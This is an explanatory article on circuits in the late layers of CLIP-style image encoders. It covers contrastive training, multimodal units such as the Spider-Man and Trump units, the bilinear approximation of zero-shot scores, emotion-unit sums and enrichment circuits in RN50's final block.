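# Circuits in the Late Layers of CLIP-Style Image Encoders

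## Contrastive image encoders, their units and the idea of a circuit

A contrastive image encoder is a neural network that learns from captions to turn a picture into a list of numbers, called the image vector. Training moves each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its training on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet.

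In the late layers of CLIP-style image encoders, the last few blocks before the image vector, researchers have found single units that respond to one concept in photographs, drawings and written words. They want to know how the network builds such a unit out of simpler visual parts. They usually answer by describing a circuit, a small piece of the network whose parts and connections compute the unit's response. This section starts with how the encoder learns and what it computes, because how much a circuit proves about the way the model recognises an image depends a good deal on both.

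### Learning from captions

CLIP has two halves. An image encoder maps a picture to a vector $u$, and a text encoder maps a caption to a vector $v$ of the same length. The similarity score of the two, as Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, define it, is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}.$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

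The model trains on batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. It scores every image against every caption, which gives $N \times N$ scores, $N$ for true pairs and $N^2-N$ for mismatches. For each image, the model has to identify the matching caption among the $N$ in the batch, and for each caption, the matching image. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct match, averaged over all $2N$ choices.

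Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each. A photo of a cat has the vector (1, 0) and a photo of a bicycle (0, 1). The caption "a sleeping cat" has (0.8, 0.6) and "a red bicycle" (0.6, 0.8). All four have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of the products:

| | "a sleeping cat" | "a red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Photo of a bicycle | 0.6 | 0.8 |

CLIP divides these scores by a temperature, a learned number that started at 0.07, and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax. For the cat photo, the divided scores are 11.4 and 8.6, so the right caption gets a probability of 0.946 and the loss is 0.056. If the two captions were swapped, the caption now paired with the photo would get a probability of 0.054 and the loss would be 2.91. Training changes the weights of both encoders so that the scores of matching pairs (0.8 here) rise and those of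 mismatched pairs (0.6) fall.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick each image's caption from among 32,767 wrong ones. This probably partly explains what the late layers contain. Representing anything that separates one caption from thousands of others helps the model find the right match, including a celebrity's name or the word on a shop sign. Early in development, they noticed that the model was beginning to read text in images.

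The same score can be used to classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. One inserts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the text vectors as static classification weights. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

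Dividing by the length of the image vector rescales all class scores for that image by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class depends only on the inner product. If researchers can write the image vector as a sum of contributions from parts of the network, each part adds a definite amount to each class's score.

### From pixels to the image vector

Radford and colleagues trained five image encoders of the ResNet family and three vision transformers. A ResNet is a convolutional network: it holds the image as a stack of maps, one per channel, and each map records how strongly its channel responds at each position. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the design. In their 50-layer version, the last stage works on a grid of 7 × 7 positions and consists of three "bottleneck" blocks. Inside each block a 1 × 1 convolution produces 512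 channels, a 3 × 3 convolution mixes neighbouring positions, and another 1 × 1 convolution expands the result to 2,048 channels. Meanwhile a shortcut carries the block's input past all three. The block ends by adding the two:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x+F(x)),$$

where $x$ comes along the shortcut, $F(x)$ is the output of the convolutional branch, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. (The first block of a stage also has to adjust the size of $x$.) A channel that receives 3 from the shortcut and −1 from the branch passes on 2. If the branch sends −5, the channel passes on 0, and nothing downstream can tell a narrow defeat from a heavy one. He and colleagues wanted the shortcut because it makes deep networks easier to train: a block with nothing useful to add can push its branch towards zero and let the input through.

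After the last block, CLIP's smallest ResNet, RN50, has 2,048 channels at 49 positions. An ordinary ResNet would average over the positions. CLIP has an attention pooling layer instead, which works as follows. It treats the 49 positions as tokens, each a vector of 2,048 numbers, puts their mean in front as an extra token, and adds a learned position vector to every one. Several attention heads then use the mean token to decide how much weight each of the 50 tokens deserves. Each head mixes the tokens by its weights and multiplies the mixture by its own matrix, and the sum over heads is the image vector. Bu and Gandelsman write this out as a double sum over heads $h$ and tokens $i$. With $u$ again for the image vector, it is

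$$u=\sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{K}\alpha_{h,i}\,z_i\,W_h .$$

Here $K$ is 49 for RN50, $z_i$ is the $i$-th token with its position vector already added, and $\alpha_{h,i}$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that falls on it (each head's shares sum to 1). The matrix $W_h$ has one row for each of the 2,048 final channels, so the formula gives the exact contribution of every channel to the image vector through every head. This holds for an image the network has already processed. The formula does not by itself predict the effect of switching a channel off, because the shares $\alpha_{h,i}$ depend on the image and might change too.

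The vision transformer has no convolutional blocks. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches, map each patch to a vector, add position vectors, and put a learned "class token" in front. For CLIP's ViT-L/14, with patches of 14 × 14 pixels in an image of 224 × 224, that makes 256 patches and one class token. Every layer then does two things in turn:

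$$z'_\ell=\text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell .$$

MSA is a set of attention heads that move information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, and LN is a normalisation that rescales a token's vector before use. The running sum $z$ is the residual stream, which every attention layer and MLP reads from and adds its output back to. CLIP normalises the last state of the class token and projects it to the image vector.

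CLIP's vision transformers apply no ReLU after each addition, so the final class token is its starting value plus the outputs that all the layers added to it. The last normalisation complicates this only slightly. Bu and Gandelsman point out that CLIP's ResNets can't be written as a sum over layers in this way, because a ReLU follows every block. In the ResNets, an exact decomposition is possible only from the output of the last block onward. Researchers have therefore used rather different methods for the two families. Radford and colleagues give the following sizes for the models.

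| Encoder | Input (pixels per side) | Depth | Final width | Length of image vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 224 | 16 blocks | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| RN50x4 | 288 | 26 blocks | 2,560 | 640 |
| RN50x16 | 384 | 40 blocks | 3,072 | 768 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 12 layers | 768 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 24 layers | 1,024 | 768 |

### Units, features and circuits

A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a transformer's MLP. A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, and features and units need not match one to one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest case of a direction.

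Many units respond to more than one kind of image, and each kind is called a facet of the unit. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects dog heads facing either left or right, and another that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The second unit is polysemantic because cats and cars are unrelated. Whether a unit's facets are related is a judgement about concepts, and CLIP makes that judgement harder. OpenAI's announcement of its research on CLIP's units describes a "Spider-Man" unit that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero. These look nothing alike, but most people would agree that they belong together. Units like this are called multimodal units.

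InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one of its middle layers, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, which makes those units polysemantic. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suspect that training produces it because it saves space. A layer of $n$ units has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In a toy case, three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. A feature of strength 1 along one of them reads as −0.5 along the other two, and a ReLU sets −0.5 to zero, so two units can carry three features as long as only one is present at a time. Cars and dogs usually meet this condition because they rarely appear in the same spot in a photograph.

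Superposition would also explain why some concepts seem to have no unit. CLIP can often tell that a photo shows San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco unit and no simple combination of units, such as "California" plus "city". They believe the information is encoded as a direction in activation space or in some more complicated way. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations in terms of learned features, to try to recover such directions.

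A circuit is a subgraph of the network that computes a later feature or an output. Its nodes are features, and its edges are the weights between them. In a convolutional network, each edge carries a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Through these weights, the car detector, for example, responds to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. An explanation of this kind can be tested and found wrong. According to Olah and colleagues, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit the weights. Understanding a circuit also requires activations on real images, because a large weight from a unit that is inactive on photographs of cars contributes nothing to recognising a car.

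Saliency maps and probes are more familiar tools than circuits, and they answer different questions. A saliency map marks the places in an image that matter for an output. Bu and Gandelsman's formula gives a similar map if one sums over the units separately at each position. The map can show that the score for "dog" comes from the lower left corner, but not what the network detected there. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether some property can be read from them. Radford and colleagues rendered the sentences of SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels, as pictures of text. A linear probe on CLIP's representation classified 80.5% of them correctly, about as well as a simple classifier that works on the words themselves. CLIP's own zero-shot classifier got 67.9% right. Better prompts might have narrowed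 the gap, but the comparison illustrates that a probe may find information in the encoder that the model hardly uses in zero-shot classification. To describe a circuit, researchers must also identify which parts of the network produce the information and through which connections.

### Guessing what a unit detects

Researchers need to name a circuit's units before they can interpret the circuit, and they base most names on two sources. The first is feature visualisation, which starts with a meaningless image and repeatedly changes its pixels to make the chosen unit respond more strongly. Olah and colleagues value it for showing what causes the unit to respond, since whatever appears in the final image is there because it activated the unit. The second is the set of images from a large collection that activate the unit most.

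Feature visualisation finds one way to excite a unit, which may show only one facet of what the unit responds to, or a muddle of several. This was a serious problem for CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) therefore used a faceted version, which steers the optimisation towards a chosen kind of image, such as a face, a logo or a piece of text. The researcher still has to think of the facet first. The paper also reports difficulty making the technique work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons that remained unclear.

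The top images are real, and they can reveal a second kind of stimulus that the optimiser missed. But which images rank highest depends on the collection, and they show only what they have in common. If they all contain a snowboarder on a slope, the unit might be detecting the snow rather than the snowboarder. They are also weak evidence of what the unit responds to at ordinary levels of activation. Goh and colleagues found that some units respond to different things at medium and strong activation, so a label based on the ten or twenty strongest images can be wrong most of the time the unit fires.

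### From curve detectors to concepts

The idea of circuits in vision goes back to *Zoom In*, which appeared in March 2020 and opened a series of articles on InceptionV1 in the online journal Distill. The series explained early layers best. Rohin Shah, who summarised it in his Alignment Newsletter, was most impressed by the work on ten units that detect curves at different angles. One of the researchers set the roughly 50,000 parameters of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, without looking at the original network. The resulting circuit detected curves, but it was worse than the original at handling colour and texture.

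One reason for this success is that curves are easy to control. A researcher can draw a curve, rotate it by ten degrees and see one unit's activation fall as its neighbour's rises. The units are also near-copies of each other at different angles, so understanding one explains the rest. Shah estimates that this reduces the work by a factor of about 50.

In the late layers of CLIP, no rotation turns a Spider-Man unit into a unit for another character, and nobody can draw a graded series of stimuli from "slightly Spider-Man" to "fully Spider-Man" as one can by bending a line. Olah and colleagues conceded that such tests take a lot of effort for abstract features, but expected the arguments from circuits to remain easy to apply. That may have been too hopeful for CLIP. They were thinking of a dog-head detector, whose inputs are snouts, eyes and fur, which are recognisable in a picture. The last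 convolution of RN50 alone has about a million weights (512 channels in, 2,048 out), and many of the units on both sides of it are abstract or polysemantic. Olah and colleagues calculated that when a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

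## Multimodal units and how a class is read from them

A weight between two polysemantic units is hard to interpret, so it matters how many of the late units are polysemantic. Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNets and judged 38 (76%) interpretable. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic, though each facet was interpretable on its own, and they could not yet interpret the remaining three (6%). With only 50 units, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%.

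"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports multimodal units in every CLIP model studied, but focuses on the mid-sized RN50x4. It also considers an older version that the CLIP team had trained to predict captions word by word. That model's units seemed much the same, so multimodal units probably depend more on the captions than on the contrastive loss.

"Interpretable" here means that the people who examined the units judged them to be so. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, put a similar question to crowd workers. Each worker saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Workers were right about 80% of the time for a CLIP ResNet-50, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well for the other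 eight networks in the study. These results come from the easiest version of the task, which used photographs from the two extremes of the unit's range. Performance fell dramatically when the photographs were less extreme. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old.

These figures don't contradict the 76%. Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from many layers and used photographs from ImageNet, which has few images likely to activate a unit for a politician or a holiday. Still, the figures are a reason to read "interpretable" as a claim about a unit's strongest activations until someone has checked the weaker ones.

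### How to study a unit

Goh and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence. The easiest to gather came from rendering English words as images, feeding them to the encoder and noting which words excited each unit most. Because all these images show black letters on a white background, their activations are similar whatever the word. To compare words across the whole layer, the researchers subtracted the average activations over 10,000 words. "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 before this subtraction, mostly because of the shared background. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still have a similarity of 0.52 after it, which the researchers report as an example of a bias that the encoder learned from its captions.

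For feature visualisation they needed a way to draw one facet at a time. Split the network into its lower layers $g$ and the remaining computation $f$, which ends at the unit. The faceted version then looks for the image $x$ that maximises

$$f(g(x))+w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

The first term is the unit's activation. The second is a bonus for resembling a chosen theme, such as faces. The researchers train a linear probe on the lower layers to tell images of faces from ordinary images, and $w$ is the probe's weights. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists, and the gradient $\nabla f$ is the rate at which the unit's activation would change with each lower-layer activation.

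Suppose two lower-layer activations are both 3, and the face probe gives each a weight of 1. The unit's gradient is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. A plain bonus, $w^{\top}g(x)$, would add 3 for each. The formula above adds 6 for the first and 0 for the second, so the optimiser gets no bonus for drawing parts of a face that don't affect the unit. Goh and colleagues got far better pictures this way. Some of the face in the result still comes from the researcher's choice of theme, so even a convincing face needs supporting evidence from real photographs.

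The most careful method was blind labelling. The researchers divided a unit's range, from its most negative activation to its most positive, into equal steps and drew a fixed number of images from each. They had to run millions of images through the encoder to fill the extreme steps. Someone who could not see the activations then sorted the images into categories. These labels give an estimate of how likely an image at a given activation is to belong to each category. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, labelled more than 1,500 images by hand across the case studies.

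This measures precision but not recall. Suppose 1,000 of a million images show a certain politician, and the unit fires strongly for 200 of those and for 10 others. Then 95% of the strong activations are correct, but the unit has missed 800 pictures of the politician. Those 800 make up only 0.08% of the images with activations near zero, so a labeller who looks at a few dozen images from that range will probably not see one.

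All of this is too slow for a whole layer. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two later methods that automate the naming. CLIP-Dissect matches a unit's activations to concepts from a fixed list, while Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, which suits polysemantic units better. Both make it easy to name thousands of units, but the quality of a name from a fixed list is limited by the concepts on that list.

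### The Trump unit

Donald Trump is the only person with a unit in every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined. They collected and labelled about 650 images that activated the Trump unit to different degrees. Activations have no natural scale, so the researchers measured them in standard deviations from zero. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and his campaign's hats.

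The Trump unit also fires, more weakly, for people close to him. To measure this, the researchers searched Google Images for various people "giving a speech at a microphone", removed pictures without a clear view of the face, and took the median activation for each person. Using the same setting for everyone made it less likely that the unit was just responding to podiums and microphones. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it, though less than Trump himself. Similarly, a unit for Barack Obama fires weakly for Michelle Obama, and one for mornings fires weakly for breakfast. A moderate activation of the Trump unit could therefore come from a poor picture of Trump or a good one of Pence, and the encoder needs other units to tell them apart.

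The unit's strongest negative activations were for musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers also tested the top ten image results for "black rights" and for "gay rights", chosen without looking at their activations. These images reliably produced activations about three to six standard deviations below zero. Photographs of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags consistently reached −4 or lower.

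The researchers measured these values before the ReLU, which sets them all to zero, so the values can't directly lower any class's score. They reflect only the weights that feed the unit, and don't show that the encoder uses the unit as a scale with Trump at one end and his opposites at the other.

Goh and colleagues found that CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with combinations of units, often ones with related meanings, rather than with a unit for each person. For example, CLIP has no Jennifer Aniston unit, but a unit for the television series *Friends* fires for her. Which people have their own unit varies between models, and seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly the public reacts to them. The researchers suspect that CLIP would have had a Hillary Clinton unit if OpenAI had collected the data in 2016 instead of 2019.

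### Regions inside regions

Other units respond to a region of the world, including its place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife, well-known people and the faces of its most common ethnicity. Many also respond to their region on an unlabeled world map. In RN50x4, 64 units (2.5%) had only geographic words among the five that activated them most. That count misses a Canada unit that responds to "hockey", and the researchers estimate the real share at about 4%, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

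The regions are nested. A Northern Hemisphere unit responds to moose, bears, coniferous forest and the whole northern third of a world map, and there are units for the United States and for its West Coast. A larger region's unit often doesn't fire when a smaller region's unit does. The Europe unit fires for the names of European cities, but the general United States unit mostly stays silent for American ones, and a unit such as the West Coast's fires instead. A researcher who looked only at the United States unit would therefore wrongly conclude that the encoder had not detected the country in a picture of Los Angeles. Activations alone can't explain why the larger unit stays silent, so one has to look at the weights that lead into it.

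RN50x4 has three units for parts of Africa, and Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for one of them. They call it the East Africa unit, but such names can be imprecise, and the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. The images that activated it strongly mostly contained flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations are much more common, and those images were mostly pictures of people of African descent. The researchers suggest that any picture of a person is weak evidence about a region, while a flag is rare but strong evidence.

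Some units that are not mainly regional also respond to places. An entrepreneurship unit fires for California on a map, an immigration unit fires for Latin America, and a unit for angels responds to "Los Angeles". Weak activity on one map could be a coincidence, so the researchers recommend trying several maps and checking that the unit also responds to the region's place names.

### Conjoined units

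The angel unit looks like a pun, and Goh and colleagues noticed a number of polysemantic units like it. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another combines actors with velociraptors. They call a unit conjoined when its concepts overlap superficially in one facet, here the spelling, and it also responds to other facets of each concept. They had explained the unit for cats and cars in InceptionV1 differently. Its visualisations showed a complete cat's head with whiskers, as well as chrome and the corners of a car, so they concluded that it detected two unrelated things rather than a common shape.

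They offer several guesses about where conjoined units come from. Early in training, the encoder may not yet distinguish "Philip" from "Philippines", and the unit may keep responding to both after other parts of the encoder have learned the difference. Perhaps the two remain hard to tell apart in some cases, such as very large lettering. Or sharing a unit may simply save space, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. They also acknowledge that the pairings could be coincidence, since with thousands of units and many facets for each concept, some pairs will share a few letters by chance. Counting how often the concepts in polysemantic units share spelling, compared with random pairs of concepts, would help to test this, but the evidence so far is a handful of striking examples.

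### Grandmother cells and object detectors

In neuroscience, a grandmother cell is a hypothetical nerve cell that responds only to one very specific thing, such as the owner's grandmother. The units in CLIP invite the comparison because Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues had reported similar cells in human patients in 2005, including one for the actress Halle Berry. Goh and colleagues set one of these cells beside two artificial units:

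| | Photographs | Drawings | Written words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cell | Halle Berry, also in costume | Sketches of her | "Halle Berry" |
| CLIP RN50x4, unit 244 | Spider-Man, spiders | Comics, spider icons | "spider" and others |
| InceptionV1, unit 483 | People's faces | No significant response | No significant response |

The last row is a plain object detector. It can be very reliable on photographs, but its response depends on how a face looks in them. The inputs that activate the CLIP unit share no such look. To trace the object detector's circuit, a researcher can look for eyes, noses and their arrangement in the layer before. For unit 244, the researcher has to explain each facet separately, and also how the facets came to share a unit.

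A CLIP unit also fires for things associated with its concept, and it is rarely the only unit that carries that concept, so it is not a grandmother cell. Goh and colleagues prefer to compare the units to the topics that language models learn, but for images: things that tend to appear in the same texts tend to activate the same unit. They also avoid the term "concept cell", fearing it would encourage people to read too much into these units.

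Human cells may not be specific to one person. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), a study of cells in the medial temporal lobe, points out that the cell known for responding to Jennifer Aniston later also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The cell might represent something that Aniston's picture brings to mind rather than Aniston herself. Similarly, the Trump unit might represent American right-wing politics of the late 2010s, with Trump as by far the most common example in the data. The 90% figure at high activations doesn't rule this out.

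The comparison with the brain has some support at a larger scale. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained on both images and text explain activity in brain scans of the human hippocampus better than networks trained on only one of the two. But these scans average over very many cells, so the result doesn't show whether any single unit works like any single cell.

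Later researchers have used the word "multimodal" for a different property. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) obtains up to two descriptions of each learned feature, one from the image patches that activate it and one from the pieces of text that do. The feature counts as multimodal if the two descriptions have a cosine similarity above 0.8 according to the text encoders of both CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model. Unlike a judgement by eye, this test is automatic and repeatable. But the text here enters the model as text, whereas the units that Goh and colleagues studied respond to words in a picture. Goh and colleagues found agreement with the text encoder less surprising, since CLIP is trained directly to produce it. A similarity threshold might also reject a good multimodal unit whose facets differ a lot, such as one with "spider" as its text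 and "man in a red costume" as its picture.

Almost all of this evidence consists of correlations between images and activations. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) provides causal evidence, but for a language transformer that captions images. Changing the activations of its multimodal units can remove the corresponding concepts from the captions. For CLIP, the equivalent question is whether changing a unit's activation changes the score of a class.

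### A thousand classes from three units each

In the simplest case, researchers fit the weights from units to classes themselves. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear probe on the last layer for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The training penalised non-zero weights, which left each class with only three units on average. The correct class was among the probe's top five predictions for 56.4% of the images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. This is poor by current standards, but the probe has few enough weights for a person to read them all in an afternoon.

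Many of the units serve whole groups of classes. A bird unit gives evidence for bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and jays, and a string instrument unit gives evidence for guitars, violins, cellos and banjos. An underwater unit supports classes that have nothing in common except water. Several of these groups resemble categories in WordNet, the hierarchical dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes, so the researchers suggest that such a hierarchy may be a universal feature of learning systems.

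That seems to go beyond the evidence. CLIP did not train on ImageNet's labels, but the probe did. With a budget of about three units, a class without a unit of its own has to make do with broad ones, and related classes will then naturally share them. The probe does show that the last layer contains units for birds and instruments and that a few of them are enough to get a long way. It doesn't show that CLIP's own classifier, which takes its weights from text, uses the same three. (Since these units also respond to writing, a word in the picture can mislead either classifier.)

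### The bilinear approximation

For zero-shot classification the text encoder supplies the weights. Goh and colleagues approximate the score, or logit, by

$$\text{logit}\approx\frac{x^{\top}W\,t}{|x|\,|t|},$$

where $x$ is the list of activations in the last layer with their positions ignored, $t$ is the text embedding and $W$ is a fixed matrix. The numerator is bilinear, which means that it is linear in $x$ if one holds $t$ fixed and linear in $t$ if one holds $x$ fixed. For a given sentence, $Wt$ is a list with one weight per unit. In RN50x4 that makes 2,560 weights, which one can read like those of a linear probe.

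The approximation depends on what the attention pooling layer does. In the exact formula, each head $h$ mixes the tokens $z_i$ with shares $\alpha_{h,i}$ that sum to 1. If the tokens are all the same vector $z$, the shares drop out:

$$u=\sum_h\Big(\sum_i\alpha_{h,i}\Big)zW_h=z\sum_hW_h.$$

Every unit then adds its activation times a fixed vector to the image vector $u$, and the inner product with a text vector is linear in the activations. (CLIP's position vectors disturb this a little, because they differ between tokens even if the image doesn't.)

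In real pictures, a unit's activation varies by position. Suppose it is 10 at one of 49 positions and 0 everywhere else. A head that spreads its attention evenly passes on the average, about 0.2. A head that places half of its attention on that position passes on about 5, roughly 25 times as much. The unit and its weights are the same in both cases, but its effect on the score depends on how the heads distribute their attention. That distribution depends on the other contents of the picture, and the bilinear formula has no term for this dependence.

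Goh and colleagues make a second simplification by using only the numerator of the cosine. The true cosine also divides by the length of the final image vector, so activating one unit slightly rescales the contributions of all the others. They call the approximation "somewhat extreme" but believe it captures the right structure.

If the bilinear picture were exact, each unit would always push the image vector along the same line. Bu and Gandelsman later replaced each unit's real contribution in the larger RN50x16 with its best single direction, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Using four directions per unit brought it back to 70.0%. One direction per unit is therefore a good first approximation, although the attention heads do use the same unit in somewhat different ways. The test took the size of each contribution from the real computation, including attention,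 so it supports the bilinear formula's directions but doesn't test its sizes.

One can also use the formula in reverse, to find the text that gives a particular unit the largest weight. Goh and colleagues did this by hill climbing, changing a text step by step and keeping changes that raised the score. The resulting texts are barely English, but the one for the unit they had named "happy" contained the words "smile" and "happiness", and the one for "sleepy" contained "in a deep sleep". Goh and colleagues state that they selected their examples from a set of 28. Even so, the agreement is some evidence that the names are right, because the names came from images and the texts came from CLIP's text encoder.

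### Sums of emotions

English has many more words for emotions than the image encoder has emotion units. Goh and colleagues wanted to know how CLIP can nevertheless match a picture to "bored" or "jealous". They took a psychologist's list of emotion words and put each into three sentences, such as "i am feeling {emotion}". For every sentence they computed the weights $Wt$. Then they trained a sparse logistic regression, a simple classifier that uses as few inputs as it can, to tell from these weights which emotion the sentence had named. The units it chose make up the sums:

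| Emotion word | Units |
|---|---|
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |

Some of the other sums are stranger. "Powerful" includes a unit for lightning, and "embarrassed" includes one for the years 2000 to 2012. "Confident" includes a unit for overweight people, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture. The researchers take these last two as a sign that CLIP relies on spurious correlations when it matches emotions to pictures.

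A negative weight means that a unit lowers the class score when it is active. Suppose the three units for "intimate", which respond to a soft smile, a heart and sickness, have weights of 1, 1 and −1. A picture with activations of 2, 1 and 0 scores 3. If the same picture is taken at a hospital bed and the sickness activation rises to 2, the score falls to 1. In OpenAI's announcement of the research, Goh and colleagues call this a reductive understanding of intimacy, because it leaves out intimate moments with people who are ill.

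"Bored = relaxed + grumpy" means that a sentence about boredom gives these two units more weight than sentences about other feelings do. It doesn't list everything that CLIP uses to recognize a picture of a bored person, because the regression selects units that separate "bored" from the other emotion words. A unit that all of these words weight equally, perhaps one for faces, would be left out however much it contributed to the score.

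The researchers also edited the sums by hand for the article, removing units that respond to bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring letters or words. A unit for a fragment of spelling would make an equation about feelings hard to read. But such units may contribute to the model's output, particularly when the picture contains writing, so removing them makes the sums look more purely conceptual than the underlying weights are.

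Because the bilinear formula is only approximate, Goh and colleagues checked the sums on the network itself. They gave the encoder a blank image, raised the activation of the top unit in each sum at the last layer, and confirmed that the score of the corresponding emotion word went up. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation between pictures and activations because it shows that changing the top unit changes the score in the direction the formula predicts.

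The test is also fairly easy to pass, because a blank image is nearly the same at every position, which is close to the one case in which the formula is exact. In a crowded photograph, the attention heads might give the same unit much less weight. The researchers tested only the first unit of each sum, so they didn't check all three terms for "intimate". To find out whether CLIP uses the units when it recognises boredom, one would have to start with photographs of bored people, check whether both units are active, and switch them off.

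Goh and colleagues arranged all the emotion words into an atlas by breaking their weight vectors into a few common factors. Two of the factors roughly matched the axes psychologists use for mood, unpleasant to pleasant and calm to excited. In these vectors $W$ is the same for every word and only $t$ changes, so all the differences between "bored" and "jealous" in the atlas come from the text encoder. The atlas may reflect how people use emotion words in captions more than how the image encoder represents faces.

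The sums also don't show how the units inside the encoder are connected. "Relaxed" and "grumpy" are both in the last layer, and neither feeds the other. Their contributions combine only in the image vector and its inner product with the text, so there need not be a later unit for boredom. In circuit terms, each sum describes a few edges from units to a score, but not which earlier units make "grumpy" fire or through what weights. Hough, Liu and Ryan studied that question in *CLIP enrichment circuits*, using the smaller RN50. They again found units for Trump, Buddha and hats, and in that model a unit can receive one facet through the shortcut and another from the convolutions.

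## Enrichment circuits in the last block of a CLIP ResNet

Every channel in the final layer of RN50 adds a number from the shortcut to a number from the last convolution. Hough, Liu and Ryan wanted to know whether the two numbers can represent different things, so that simply adding them makes a late unit more general. They used RN50 because the weights of the larger RN50x4 were not yet public.

They define an enrichment circuit as one in which a unit in the final layer combines one facet from the shortcut with a different facet from the convolutional branch. They call this definition tentative and say it deserves more rigour. If late units work this way, a Trump unit might be the sum of one unit that detects his written name and another that detects his picture.

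If channel $k$ receives $s_k$ along the shortcut and $c_k$ from the branch, its output is $y_k=\text{ReLU}(s_k+c_k)$. In this block, the shortcut connects each channel only to the channel with the same index in the previous block, with a weight of exactly 1. Researchers can therefore read $s_k$ and $c_k$ exactly from the network for any image. Because $s_k$ has already passed through a ReLU, it can't be negative, but $c_k$ can.

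### Expanded weights

The two numbers show where a unit's activation comes from, but not what made the earlier units fire. To trace that, Hough, Liu and Ryan used expanded weights, a technique that *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes. (Chelsea Voss also mentored the CLIP study.) Researchers can look up the weights between two channels in neighbouring layers, but for channels further apart they have to multiply the weight matrices of the layers between them. In practice, they replace each nonlinear step with the closest linear one and take the gradient of the later unit with respect to the earlier one. The result is again a grid of weights.

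This lets researchers skip the narrow layers inside a block, such as the 512-channel layers in RN50's last block. Voss and colleagues point out that such layers are often polysemantic because so much information has to fit into them, and that a connection to the wider layer before them is often easier to understand.

Hough, Liu and Ryan reduced each grid to its magnitude, which indicates how strong the connection is, and its mean, which indicates roughly whether the earlier unit excites or inhibits the later one. They ranked connections by magnitude and report that the mean gave roughly the same order. But the two can differ. For example, a 3 × 3 grid with 4 in the centre and −0.5 in the other eight places has a mean of zero, although the earlier unit strongly excites the later one when it fires at the centre. Reducing the grid to two numbers also discards its spatial arrangement, which made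 the car detector in InceptionV1 understandable as windows above wheels.

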